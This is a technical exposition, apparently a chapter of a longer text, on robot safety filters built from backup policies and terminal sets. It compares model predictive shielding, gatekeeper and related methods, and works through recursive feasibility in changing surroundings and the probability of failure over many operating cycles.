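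A *fallback policy* is any manoeuvre that a computer has checked for safety over a finite horizon, with no guarantee about what follows. A *backup policy* also ends in a known invariant set, called the *terminal set*. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three methods that rely on backup policies. Under its definition, a backup policy must keep the robot in the terminal set once it is there. From a region around that set, the policy must also bring the robot into it within a fixed time T_B while keeping the robot in the safe set.

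For a car, swerving past an obstacle is a fallback policy if the check stops when the swerve ends. Braking to a stop is a backup policy, as long as standing still is safe. The track robot can't stand still safely indefinitely, because its battery drains even when it doesn't move. Stopping 400 metres from the charger with 50% charge is only a fallback policy, safe for 300 seconds. The track robot's backup policy is to drive to the charger at top speed, and its terminal set contains the states at a working charger with at least 20% charge.

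Bastani (2019) writes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* that most robots have some safe resting state, such as standing upright for a walking robot, hovering for a quadcopter, or treading water for a swimming robot. These states are safe only against the dangers included in the model. For example, hovering drains a quadcopter's battery, so it is a terminal set only if the model leaves out the battery.

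Some resting states are unstable, such as an upright pole on a cart. Bastani defines a region around such a state in which a simple feedback rule provably keeps the robot safe, and uses the whole region as the terminal set. His proof requires polynomial dynamics. For other systems he uses a polynomial approximation, so the formal guarantee no longer applies, although he reports that safety holds in practice.

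### The remainder of the last plan

*Recursive feasibility* means that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later planning step. Backup policies provide this property by induction. Suppose the model is exact, the safe set doesn't change, and the robot has an accepted plan of N steps that ends in the terminal set. After the robot carries out the first step, the remaining N − 1 steps are still safe and still end in the terminal set. From there, some command keeps the robot in the terminal set for one more step. Adding that command gives a new safe plan of N steps, and the same argument applies at the next planning step.

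If the computer finds a better plan that also ends in the terminal set, the robot can switch to it. If the computer finds none or runs out of time, the robot follows the rest of the old plan.

For example, a car is moving at 10 metres per second, 25 metres from a wall, and needs 10 metres to stop. Once a second, its computer checks the plan "coast for one second, then brake to a stop". The first check succeeds because the plan needs 20 metres. A second later the car is 15 metres from the wall, the same plan still needs 20, and the check fails, so the car finishes the first plan by braking and stops 5 metres short of the wall. If the computer checked ten times a second, the car could coast for longer and stop about a metre away.

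Unlike the return condition, a backup policy needs an invariant set from the start, but a very small one is enough because the finite plans enlarge it. On the track, simulating the drive home for up to 300 seconds adds every state within 300 metres that has enough charge for the trip. Simulating it for 800 seconds recovers the entire invariant set from the first section without needing a formula for it.

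### Three filters

Kim and colleagues compare three *safety filters*, programs that sit between the robot's motors and the policy doing its task, which we call the desired policy. A good filter leaves the desired policy's commands unchanged unless they would make the robot unsafe.

A *backup control barrier function* keeps the robot in the set of states from which starting the backup policy immediately would bring it safely to the terminal set. This set is invariant because, after the robot runs the backup for a moment, the rest of the manoeuvre is still safe and the robot then stays in the terminal set. At every instant, the computer simulates the backup for a time T_B and measures how close the trajectory comes to danger and how far inside the terminal set it ends. A quadratic program then picks the command closest to the desired one that keeps these margins from shrinking too fast. The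 backup only defines the constraints, and the robot may never run it. In practice, the quadratic program checks a finite number of points along the simulated trajectory, so a designer has to space them closely enough.

In *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, Singletary (2022) developed this approach for real machines, using backup controllers to keep racing drones from colliding or leaving a permitted area. One version, simple enough to run on a microcontroller, mixes the desired command with the backup command and gives the backup more weight as the drone approaches the boundary.

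In Bastani's *model predictive shielding*, the computer simulates the desired policy for one update interval and then the backup policy for up to N steps. If the simulated robot reaches the terminal set safely, the desired policy keeps control for that interval. Otherwise the backup takes over. Computing time grows in proportion to N, and a designer can safely cap it by treating an unfinished check as a failure.

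Bastani divides the backup into a recovery policy, which drives the robot to the terminal set, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. Without the recovery policy, a robot whose terminal set contains only states at rest could never move. The recovery policy can come from reinforcement learning and needs no proof of its own, because the computer checks its result before relying on it. A bad recovery policy makes the filter intervene more often but doesn't make the robot unsafe. The robot need not come to a complete stop after the backup takes over, because the desired policy regains control as soon as a check succeeds.

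The third filter, gatekeeper, uses the same simulated trajectories but varies when the backup begins. It simulates following the desired policy for various durations up to a limit T_H, then the backup, and keeps the longest duration that works. The robot switches to the backup only when no positive duration works. Like shielding, gatekeeper only simulates trajectories forwards, which keeps the computation light (*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*). A backup control barrier function also has to compute how the simulated trajectory changes with the robot's current state.

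Shielding is a special case of gatekeeper that tries only one duration, a single update interval. If that interval passes the check, gatekeeper's search also finds it, provided T_H is at least that long. So whenever shielding leaves the desired command unchanged, gatekeeper does too. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for the backup control barrier function, but only for states in the interior of the region where that filter is inactive. At the edge, the filter may have to intervene immediately.

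Gatekeeper can also accept a state from which the backup would fail if it started immediately. The robot must then keep following the desired policy until the backup becomes available, so the filter stores the switching time and counts it down between searches. If the model is exact, the same induction as before shows that the next search finds at least the remainder of the stored trajectory.

### How close the filters come to the viability kernel

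Kim and colleagues compare the filters on a *double integrator*, a point in a plane whose commands set its acceleration, up to 0.5 metres per second squared along each axis. The point must avoid a disk centred on the origin. The desired policy follows the line y = 2, and the backup policy moves the point to the line y = −2 and keeps it there. The researchers computed the viability kernel by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and plotted it with the filters' sets for points moving to the right at 2 metres per second.

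The backup requires the point to cross from one side of the disk to the other. If the point starts on the line y = 2, accelerates downwards as hard as it can and keeps its forward speed, it reaches y = 0 after 2.8 seconds, 5.7 metres further on. A backup that starts 5.7 metres before the disk's centre can therefore hit the disk, although a point that stays on y = 2 clears it if the disk's radius is less than 2 metres.

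In such a state, the backup control barrier function and shielding reject the desired policy because they evaluate switching to the backup immediately or almost immediately. Gatekeeper accepts it if T_H is long enough for the point to get past the stretch where the backup would hit the disk. In the plot, gatekeeper leaves the desired policy in control over a visibly larger region than the other two filters do. The review gives no areas, so we can't say what fraction of the kernel each filter recovers. The plot also covers only one velocity and one backup policy.

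### Model predictive control with a terminal set

Model predictive control usually achieves recursive feasibility in the same way. At every step, the controller solves an optimisation problem that requires the plan's last state to lie in a terminal set.

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) turned this into a filter for learned controllers. At every step, an optimisation chooses the command closest to the learned one from which a safe plan still reaches the terminal set. The method searches for a new backup manoeuvre each time instead of fixing one in advance, but it has to solve an optimisation problem rather than run a simulation. Bastani objected that this is practical for linear dynamics but much harder for nonlinear ones.

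The induction above relied on an exact model. Wabersich and Zeilinger instead use a linear model with bounded disturbances. The computer plans as if there were no disturbances, and a feedback rule keeps the real system inside a *tube*, a region of fixed size around the planned states. The plan has to keep the whole tube within the constraints, so the rest of the plan is still safe when the system deviates from the planned states.

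Their terminal set needs only a known control law that keeps the system within its constraints forever from any state in the set. The set doesn't have to be invariant, so the track robot's start set of "80% and within 500 metres" would qualify even though the robot leaves it on the way home (their theorems cover only linear dynamics). If the set isn't invariant, the optimisation problem may have no solution at some later step. When that happens, the algorithm follows what remains of the last successful plan, which it has stored, and then applies the terminal set's control law. The stored plan is unnecessary with an invariant set, because the optimisation then always has a solution.

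A simulation tested the filter on a mass attached to a spring and a damper, with model parameters that were 20% wrong. The size of the tube was chosen using 600 measurements and calculated to be valid with probability 0.97. Without the filter, the learning signal would have broken the constraints within the first few steps. The filter changed the signal only near the edge of the safe region. The terminal set can also grow during operation, because a state from which the computer has found a safe plan can serve as the end of a later plan. In the simulation, the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

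Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025, starting from the largest possible terminal set. They required every plan for their simulated car to end in the viability kernel, which they had computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The table shows their results with this constraint alongside the results without it from the previous section.

| Planning horizon | Safe runs without a terminal set | Safe runs with a terminal set |
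|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 s | 90% | 100% |
| 0.4 s | 98% | 99% |

With the terminal set, safety no longer depends on planning far ahead. The set already contains every state that is safe forever, so the only benefit of a longer plan is better task performance. One run with the longest plans still failed. The proof assumes an exact value function, but the computer had only a grid approximation. The terminal set also made task performance slightly worse at a 0.2-second horizon, where the controller with the set outperformed the one without it in only 46% of trials.

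The robot arm that Wang and colleagues tested succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with its learned terminal set and in only 3 without it. The learned set was approximate, however, and the induction holds only if the robot really can stay in the set. Such sets are still hard to find for complex robots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes that the designer already has a linear backup policy and an invariant set for it.

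### Leaving out the terminal set

Some controllers have no terminal set and rely on a long horizon and a suitable cost function. In an early analysis, Lars Grüne assumed that the safe set was itself invariant. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition very hard to ensure.

Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014), in *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, removed that assumption. Their controller steers the system to a resting state and penalizes each step more the further the system is from that state. They assume that no disturbances occur and that, near the resting state, the total penalty for reaching it and staying there is at most a fixed multiple of the penalty for one step.

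Suppose a plan of N steps costs at most C, and every step outside some neighbourhood of the resting state costs at least M. If N exceeds C/M, the plan must enter the neighbourhood, or it would cost more than C. Boccia and colleagues prove that for a somewhat larger N, the plan gives its last command from a state in the neighbourhood. By assumption, a safe continuation exists from there, so the controller can extend the remainder of the plan as before. The cost function thus replaces the terminal constraint. The required horizon grows roughly like (C/M) ln C as C increases.

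C can become very large near the edge of the viability kernel, where reaching the resting state may take a long time. Boccia and colleagues show this with a linear system that has two state variables. The second variable doubles at every step and must not exceed 1, and the controller can subtract at most 1 from it. The first variable starts at 0.5.

| Starting value of the second variable | Shortest horizon that works |
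|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 6 steps |
| 0.999 | 7 steps |
| 0.9999 | 10 steps |
| 0.99999 | 13 steps |
| 0.999999 | 16 steps |

The distance to the limit can at most double in one step, so starting ten times closer eventually requires about three more steps. The proven bound is far looser and, for linear systems, grows slightly more than tenfold each time the distance to the edge of the kernel shrinks tenfold. Perez and colleagues describe the horizons that the 2014 analysis requires as "typically very large".

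Perez and colleagues avoid such horizons by weighting the last part of the plan more heavily. The idea comes from *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint* (Limon, Alamo and colleagues, 2006), which dropped the terminal constraint but kept a terminal cost. Perez and colleagues replace that terminal cost with the cost of M further planned steps, multiplied by a weight λ. Let Ω be the set of states near the resting point where this extra cost, before weighting, is at most β. Suppose a controller that plans only those M steps already works in Ω. If the best plan isn't in Ω after its first N steps, it never entered Ω during them. Each of those steps then costs at least some minimum d, and the weighted part costs more than λβ, so the total is more than Nd + λβ. A best plan that costs no more than this must therefore reach Ω, although no constraint requires it to.

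Raising λ enlarges the region in which this argument applies, but never beyond the region that an explicit terminal constraint would give with the same Ω and N. On almost the same two-variable system, Perez and colleagues used 16 planned steps in total and weights from 1.3 to 10,000. Raising λ also weakens the guarantee on task performance, because the system's total cost may be up to λ times the best possible. To certify a region, a designer still has to calculate α (the fraction of each step's cost by which the total must fall), β and d near the resting point, which requires some of the work of computing a terminal set.

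These results apply to systems that are supposed to settle into a single state. A robot that monitors a forest has no such state, and a cost function that drew it towards its charger would work against its task. An explicit terminal set suits this robot better because it restricts only where each plan ends, and the robot rarely has to follow a plan to its end.

### The price of a poor backup

A filter with a backup policy checks only whether one particular manoeuvre works, so it may block a safe action because the designer chose a poor manoeuvre. Suppose the track robot's backup is to drive home at half speed, which uses 0.2 percentage points of charge per metre instead of 0.1. A fully charged robot that drives straight out at top speed then has to turn back after 267 metres, although it could go 400 metres and still get home at full speed.

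Even a good backup can interfere if the filter requires it to be available immediately. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two simulations. In the first, a robot has to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup is to hide in a pocket at the side. In the second, a car drives along a clear motorway lane, and its backup is to cross a neighbouring lane, which contains another vehicle, to reach an empty one. The percentages in the table are averages over five trials.

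| | Backup control barrier function | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: desired policy in control | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | no | no | yes |
| Motorway: desired policy in control | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Motorway: computing time | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms |

On the motorway, the first two filters made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear. In the hallway, they sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. The safety guarantee held, but the robot never reached the goal, which is a failure for long-duration autonomy. Gatekeeper kept the robot in the pocket during the obstacle's first pass, then let it leave after verifying that a later switch to the backup would be safe.

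Gatekeeper loses most of its advantage over shielding if T_H is too short or the durations it tests are too far apart. A longer or finer search takes more computation, but testing the durations in parallel cut the average computation time in the hallway from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds. If the backup fails from every state along the desired route, no switching time helps, and the designer needs a better backup or several to choose from.

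## When the surroundings are unknown or change

The induction behind backup policies assumes that the safe set doesn't change. That assumption usually fails in unstructured environments, such as forests, hospitals and streets, where nobody can give the robot a complete and permanent map. The robot's plans have to stay within a *perceived safe set*, the states that its sensors and mapping software currently certify as safe, and every sensor update can change this set.

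### What the induction needs from the sensors

Let P_k be the perceived safe set after the k-th sensor update, and suppose the robot has accepted a plan that stays in P_k and ends at rest there. If the sensing is sound, P_k contains only states that are safe. If states certified as safe also stay certified, P_k lies inside P_(k+1), so the rest of the plan is still acceptable after the next update and the induction continues.

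A car in fog can treat the end of the visible road like the wall in the earlier example. At 10 metres per second, with 25 metres of clear road in view, the car can again accept the plan "coast for one second, then brake". If the fog then thickens and the car sees no more road, it still has enough certified road left to brake.

Now suppose a deer steps onto the road 8 metres ahead. The rest of the plan leads into the deer, and the car cannot brake any harder. The plan was safe against everything the car knew about when accepting it, but the car is now in an inevitable collision state unless it can swerve.

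For the induction to hold, the new set only has to contain the rest of the current plan, at the times when the robot will be there. Other certified space can be lost, so a deer behind the car doesn't affect the argument. A robot that loses its plan can still survive if it happens to have another one, but the induction no longer guarantees that it does.

### Unseen space in a static world

If nothing moves and the sensors make no mistakes, a robot can keep space certified as free by remembering everything it has seen. Janson and colleagues define the certified free space as all the free space observed so far. They call a policy safe if its next action cannot cause a collision in any environment that matches the observations.

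Under this definition, the robot has to treat all unseen space as solid, because one of the environments that match its observations has obstacles everywhere it hasn't seen. In that environment, the robot would crash if it entered a state from which it couldn't avoid leaving the observed free space. A safe policy therefore never lets the robot enter such a state, however likely it is that the space ahead is empty.

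How fast the robot may drive therefore depends on how far it can see. The car in the fog may drive at 10 metres per second if it sees 10 metres ahead, but it needs to see 40 metres ahead to drive at 20. One vehicle that Janson and colleagues simulated has much weaker brakes, and would need about 40 metres of observed space to drive straight at its top speed of 9 metres per second.

The robot may still guess what lies beyond its view, because the guess only affects which safe action it chooses. In the simulations, it assumes that unseen space is empty, apart from short extensions of the walls it has already seen. To test a state, the computer checks whether the robot could stop within the observed free space by braking straight ahead, while turning left or while turning right. The state is acceptable if at least one of these manoeuvres works. The manoeuvres are backup policies, and their terminal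 set consists of all states at rest in that space. Because the test considers only three manoeuvres, it may reject some safe states, but it never accepts a state from which a collision is unavoidable.

A bad guess slows the robot down but does not make it unsafe. In a simulated maze, the vehicle approached corners in a wide arc without being programmed to. This let it see more of the next corridor, so it had to slow down less. On random hallway maps, an earlier learning-based planner, which trades collision risk against speed, matched the vehicle's average travel time only at a collision probability of roughly 5%.

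Janson and colleagues' method had no collisions, but this follows from their assumptions that obstacles never move, sensing and motion are free of noise, and the robot always knows exactly where it is. Over a long deployment, relying on the union of all observations becomes risky. If the sensors once register a glass door as free space, the robot keeps that error, and a month-old observation of a clear path doesn't rule out a tree that fell last night. A designer can let old observations expire, but then certified space doesn't stay certified.

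### A route home over unmapped ground

A recharging robot must also reserve the energy ρ for its trip home, but there is no formula for ρ in an unmapped place. Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, take the route from an exploration planner, a program that builds a map as the robot moves and regularly computes a path back to the charger. They smooth the path's corners because their barrier functions must not change abruptly. The controller then makes the robot follow a reference point that moves along the smoothed path according to the remaining energy.

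In their model, a robot moving at speed v draws power m₀ + m₁v + m₂v², where the three constants are positive. The energy per metre is therefore m₀/v + m₁ + m₂v, which is lowest at v = √(m₀/m₂). The track robot's battery drained at the same rate at any speed, so it used the least energy by returning at full speed. Under this more realistic model, a slower return may use less energy.

Fouad and colleagues tested the method in a physics-based simulator and on real robots that mapped their surroundings as they went. They assume that a path to the charger exists and that obstacles don't move, so a route the robot has explored stays open.

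A blocked route can break the guarantee at once. Suppose the track robot is 400 metres from its charger with 65% charge when a door closes on the direct route, and the only detour is 500 metres long. The closure lowers h, the charge minus the 20% reserve and the charge needed for the trip, from 5 to −5. The robot can drive only 450 metres before it reaches the reserve, 50 metres short of the charger. The barrier condition limits how fast h falls as the robot moves, but no command can prevent a sudden drop caused by a closing door.

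The designer could require enough charge for the detour at all times, which is 70% at this distance. That works only if the robot learns before setting off that the door is closed. Suppose the door is 100 metres from the charger, the detour begins at the robot's starting point, and the robot finds the door closed only on arrival. It would drive 300 metres to the door, 300 metres back and 500 metres along the detour, using 110 percentage points of charge. A full battery has only 80 above the minimum.

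Another robot can also block access by occupying the charger. In his thesis, *Control Barrier Functions For Energy Sufficiency In Mobile Robot Systems*, Fouad (2023) adds constraints that keep robots from using a shared charger at the same time, and works out how many robots one charger can serve. This is possible because the robots can coordinate their visits, but they have no such control over a door.

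### Choosing among several fallback policies

If the surroundings change, one prepared manoeuvre may stop working while another still works. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the robot a library of fallback policies, such as stopping, reversing or moving off in various directions. The library can also contain the desired policy, and the robot can add new manoeuvres as it discovers its surroundings.

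At every control step, the computer simulates each policy for a time T against the current perceived safe set and records its smallest margin of safety. It discards the policies that fail. Each remaining policy supplies a constraint on the commands, as the backup policy does in a backup control barrier function. The filter selects the policy whose constraint allows the widest range of commands, then picks the command in that range closest to the desired one. If every policy fails, the robot follows the one with the largest margin, which may not keep it safe.

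A larger library is more likely to contain a manoeuvre that works. If some safe path keeps at least half a metre away from every obstacle, a policy in the library that always stays less than half a metre from that path is safe too. In a simulated warehouse with 45 moving obstacles, a drone with 4 escape directions in its library failed in 8 of 100 trials, and one with 64 failed in none. The average computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds, because the computer can simulate the policies in parallel.

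Kim and colleagues state that a successful simulation over T does not establish recursive feasibility. They prove recursive feasibility only when the dynamics and constraints are fixed and the simulated margin of each backup policy in the library is a valid control barrier function. These conditions exclude the changing surroundings for which they designed the filter. They compare their approach to the common practice of running model predictive control without a terminal set, which often works well despite lacking this guarantee.

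### The hospital corridor

Their hardest test puts a delivery robot in the narrow corridors of a simulated hospital. Two or three stretchers come along the corridor at 3.0 metres per second and fill its usable width, so the robot can't pass them. It can't outrun them indefinitely either, because its top speed is 2.85 metres per second. Stopping in the corridor would leave it in their way. It has to enter a side room, wait, and then continue to its goal.

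The robot sees up to 24 metres where nothing blocks its view, and simulates each policy for 7.2 seconds, which is too short to reveal that a retreat will eventually fail. When the robot retreats at top speed, the stretchers gain only 0.15 metres per second on it, or about 1.1 metres in 7.2 seconds. In a long enough corridor, a retreat with a 24-metre head start would fail only after 160 seconds, so it can pass the check repeatedly while the gap closes.

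Kim and colleagues ran 100 cases, each with 50 moving people as well as the stretchers. A case counted as a success if the robot reached its goal within 180 seconds without a collision and the controller always found a permitted command.

| Filter | Manoeuvres available | Success | Collision or no permitted command | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy library | library, including side rooms | 86% | 12% | 2% |
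| Policy library, smallest-change rule | same library | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| Multiple backup barrier functions | same library | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| gatekeeper | retreat only | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Model predictive shielding | retreat only | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| Backup control barrier function | retreat only | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The last three filters had one fixed backup manoeuvre, retracing the robot's path. The stretchers are faster than the robot, so this was bound to fail sooner or later, and none of these filters could send the robot into a room. Their low scores are therefore mostly due to this backup, and don't show that gatekeeper or shielding would do badly with a better one. Kim and colleagues also designed the test for their own method.

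The second row is more informative because its filter had the same library and simulations as the first row's, and differed only in choosing the policy that changes the desired command least. This rule tends to keep the robot on its route until the stretchers are too close for it to reach a room. Having a safe manoeuvre in the library is therefore not enough, because the robot can drive past the last point from which the manoeuvre works.

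The advantage over a single fallback policy also depends on the setting. In another simulation, a drone flew among 48 moving spheres. The policy-library filter succeeded in all 100 trials, and a version that could only retreat succeeded in 99. In the experiments with real robots, a motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robots and the people walking around them. These experiments show that the filter runs fast enough, but they don't test it with a safe set perceived through the robot's own sensors.

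### When stopping does harm

The stretchers make a resting state unsafe by running into the stopped robot. A stopped vehicle can also endanger people without being hit. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained about driverless cars that had stopped in the way of its crews. Such a car would count as safe under a safe set that covers only the car's own collisions.

Getting to a resting state can be dangerous too. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled the software the following month because the car should have stayed where it was after such a crash. Pulling over is usually a sensible backup policy, since a car at the kerb is safer than one in a traffic lane, but here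 the taxi had already stopped, and moving it caused further harm.

A robot can also lose the ability to reach a resting state that remains safe. Kim and colleagues simulated a car that drives onto black ice, which cuts its tyres' grip to a quarter. The car has no information about the ice until it reaches it. If the car in the fog lost three quarters of its braking, it would need 40 metres to stop instead of 10, and the plan it had accepted a moment earlier would no longer work.

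At 10 metres per second, the filters that could only brake failed in 62 to 78% of the trials. The policy-library filter, which could also change lanes, had no failures in 100 trials. The filter with multiple backup barrier functions had failed every hospital case, but it had no failures here either. It needed 494 milliseconds per step, compared with 6 for the policy-library filter. The ranking of the filters therefore depends on the kind of change, but braking or retreating alone worked poorly in both tests.

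### Obstacles that nobody has seen yet

A robot can prepare for moving obstacles it can't yet see. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every hidden area, such as the space behind a parked lorry, may contain a moving obstacle that can't exceed a known speed. The robot encloses each hidden area in a polygon and expands the polygon at that speed. It must always have a backup policy that keeps it out of the expanding polygons and brings it into a terminal set.

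This replaces the requirement that certified space stay safe with a weaker condition that can hold even when things move. Suppose that at noon the robot predicts where a hidden obstacle could be at 12:00:10. If it repeats the prediction for 12:00:10 five seconds later, the new region must lie inside the old one. An obstacle that comes out of hiding then enters only space that the robot had already planned to avoid at that moment, so the backup plan remains valid.

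Between sensor updates, the polygons meet this condition by construction, but at an update they may change abruptly. If a passing lorry hides ground that the robot has just seen to be empty, and the software hasn't stored that observation, a new polygon appears there at once. The proof of recursive feasibility therefore assumes that after every update the robot's state still allows a valid backup manoeuvre. The filter has to check this each time, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the check will succeed.

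The terminal set is also difficult, because standing still is not safe here. If a robot stops 2 metres from a hidden area and obstacles can move at up to 1 metre per second, the expanding polygon reaches the robot after 2 seconds. Stopping is therefore only a fallback policy. To stay safe for longer, the robot has to move away at least as fast as the polygon grows or find shelter. Kim and colleagues assume that the designer has verified a terminal set in which the backup policy achieves this.

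Their benchmark uses a simpler terminal set. For the robot that controls its acceleration, they require half a metre of extra clearance at the end of a 0.25-second backup, whatever the robot's velocity. This set is not invariant, because a robot at rest on its edge needs about a second to reach its top speed of 1 metre per second, and the polygon gains on it until then. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the benchmark runs for this robot. The program also checks only a finite number of moments along the manoeuvre, as with other backup control barrier functions.

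In the most crowded cases, this robot completed its route in 70% of 100 trials with 50 small moving obstacles. A robot that steers like a car but sets its speed directly completed its route in 86% of trials with 30 obstacles. These were the best results among the filters and planners that treated all their constraints as hard. The filter took less than 5 milliseconds per update, far less than the competing methods that planned ahead. In an experiment with real robots at a blind crossing, a robot using a filter that ignored hidden areas reacted too late and collided. With the new filter, the robot steered away from the hidden area before the other robot came into view.

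The guarantee covers only the motions that the prediction includes. If the prediction limits speed to 1 metre per second, the guarantee doesn't cover a running child. A designer can raise the limit, but the polygons then grow faster and leave the robot less room. Once the limit exceeds the robot's top speed, moving away no longer works as a terminal policy, as with the stretchers.

### Assuming that the next plan exists

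A drone flying close to people may not even have a verified terminal set. *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that compares the positions the drone could reach with those that any part of a person's body could reach. If the person's set contained all of the drone's, the drone would have no position that was certain to be clear of the person. The planner therefore picks a first command for which this doesn't happen at any of the next 40 steps (one second).

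Passing this test doesn't prove that a safe path exists. The drone may have a clear position at each of two consecutive steps but be unable to get from one to the other. To keep the computation fast, the planner also compares the drone's set with each part of the body separately, so the set can pass the test even when the parts together cover it completely. Neither problem arises at the next step, because the first command fixes the drone's position exactly. Schaefer and colleagues therefore prove safety for one step, or 0.025 seconds, provided the model and the sensing are exact and the person stays within assumed limits on speed and acceleration.

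Everything after that step depends on recursive feasibility, which they list as an assumption. They could have replaced this assumption with a terminal set, but they consider computing one intractable for a drone and whole human bodies moving in three dimensions. Instead, they checked whether the planner ever ran out of permitted commands.

It never did in their nominal runs, either in simulation or in real flights. The nominal results exclude runs that began with the drone right next to a person and moments when the tracking software made a gross error, such as suddenly placing the person somewhere else. In those cases, the planner relaxed the constraint and steered the drone away from the person without a collision. But a robot that works among people for months will encounter tracking errors regularly, so any test of the assumption should include them.

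The simulations replayed 50 recordings of human movement, so the people in them could not react to the drone. In a corridor 2 metres wide with a ceiling too low to fly over the person, the drone avoided the person and the walls in every run and reached its goal in 82% of them. In eight real flights of about a minute each, the drone followed a person who walked and turned freely, and it stayed safe in all of them. At 40 plans per second, the real flights included roughly 19,000 planning steps, but these steps are far from independent because they come from only eight flights.

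## When each cycle carries a small chance of failure

The drone completed about 19,000 planning steps over eight flights without a failure. Even if those steps had been independent, a drone that failed once in 10,000 steps would have had a 15% chance of completing them all without failing, and at 40 steps per second it would fail about every four minutes. Flights without a failure can't show that the chance of failure is zero, yet the earlier sections' proofs of indefinite safety hold only if it is. If the chance is small but not zero, the designer has to work out how long the robot is likely to run before it fails.

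### From one cycle to many

The return condition has a probabilistic version. Suppose that from every state in the start set, whatever happened earlier, the robot has at least a 1 − p chance of staying in the safe set and returning to the start set in time. It then completes n cycles with probability at least (1 − p)^n.

If the robot has a chance of exactly 0.001 of failing in each cycle, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 cycles and zero chance of surviving forever. Its mean life is 1,000 cycles, counting the one in which it fails, and half of such robots fail within 693 cycles. On the track, a trip and a recharge can take 600 seconds, so 1,000 cycles can take about a week.

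The chance may also change from cycle to cycle. Let p_k be the chance of failing in cycle k, given that the robot survived every earlier cycle. The probability of surviving forever is then the infinite product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)… If every p_k is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite.

Because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of surviving n cycles is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n failure chances. This bound goes to zero as n grows if the sum over all cycles is infinite. If that sum is finite, the failure chances from some cycle onwards add up to less than one half, so a robot that reaches that cycle has a probability of more than one half of surviving forever. It has a positive chance of reaching that cycle because it has to survive only finitely many cycles first.

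The table compares several patterns, with a year taken as 52,560 cycles of ten minutes.

| Chance of failure in cycle k | Survives 1,000 cycles | Survives a year | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 99.0% | 59% | 0 |
| 0.001/k | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0 |
| 0.001/k² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the last row, the chances of failure add up to only about 0.0016. In the row above it, they add up to infinity, but so slowly that the probability of survival takes more than 10^300 cycles to fall to one half. A robot that is certain to fail eventually may therefore keep working for longer than anyone needs it, while one with a constant 0.001 chance of failure per cycle will probably fail within two weeks.

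### What could make the chances fall

If the chance of failure per cycle stays constant, however small, its sum over endless cycles is infinite. If a sensor misreads the charge once in a million cycles and each misreading strands the robot, the robot will eventually be stranded. The robot has a chance of surviving forever only if its chance of failure per cycle falls fast enough for that sum to be finite.

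One way is to keep increasing the reserve. Suppose the energy for a trip follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A reserve of √(13.8 + 4 ln k) standard deviations above the mean keeps the chance of running short on trip k below 0.001/k². The reserve is then 7.4 percentage points on the first trip, 12.9 on the thousandth and 16.6 on the millionth. It would eventually exceed the battery's capacity, but it grows so slowly that the battery would be large enough for any number of trips a real robot could make. The weakness is the assumption of a normal distribution. By the millionth trip, the calculation relies on the distribution's shape more than eight standard deviations above the mean, and a jammed wheel or a software fault is far more likely to push energy use that high than the formula allows.

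The chance of failure per cycle can also fall over time because only some robots have a defect, and they have it from the start. Suppose one robot in 1,000 leaves the factory with a bad charging contact and fails in its first cycle, while the other 99.9% never fail. The chance of failure is 0.001 in the first cycle and zero afterwards. A test of one cycle per robot couldn't distinguish this fleet from one in which every robot has a 0.001 chance of failing in every cycle.

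### Bounded disturbances and unbounded noise

Each cycle's chance of failure can be zero if disturbances have a known limit and the robot can handle the worst of them. If wind adds at most 20 seconds to the track robot's trip home, two extra percentage points of charge cover every case, and the return condition can hold forever.

*Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Jacumet and colleagues, 2022) uses such a limit to make a risk-taking controller safe. The main controller plans with *chance constraints*, which allow a small probability of violating a constraint. As in model predictive shielding, a backup controller takes over if the next command might put the system outside the set of states from which the backup works. That set is invariant under all permitted disturbances, so the paper's linear system stays within its constraints forever, however much risk the main controller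 accepts in its plans.

Normally distributed noise is unbounded. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that, in the systems it studies, unbounded noise drives the state out of the safe set in finite time with probability 1. But noise doesn't have to affect every state. If it comes only from the motors, there may be none while the robot is parked with its motors off.

*Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) covers processes that move in discrete steps under a fixed control rule. A set is *absorbing* if the next state is in the set with probability 1 whenever the current state is. The paper shows that if the safe set is compact and the probabilities for the next state vary continuously with the current one, the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every state exactly when the safe set contains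 no nonempty absorbing set.

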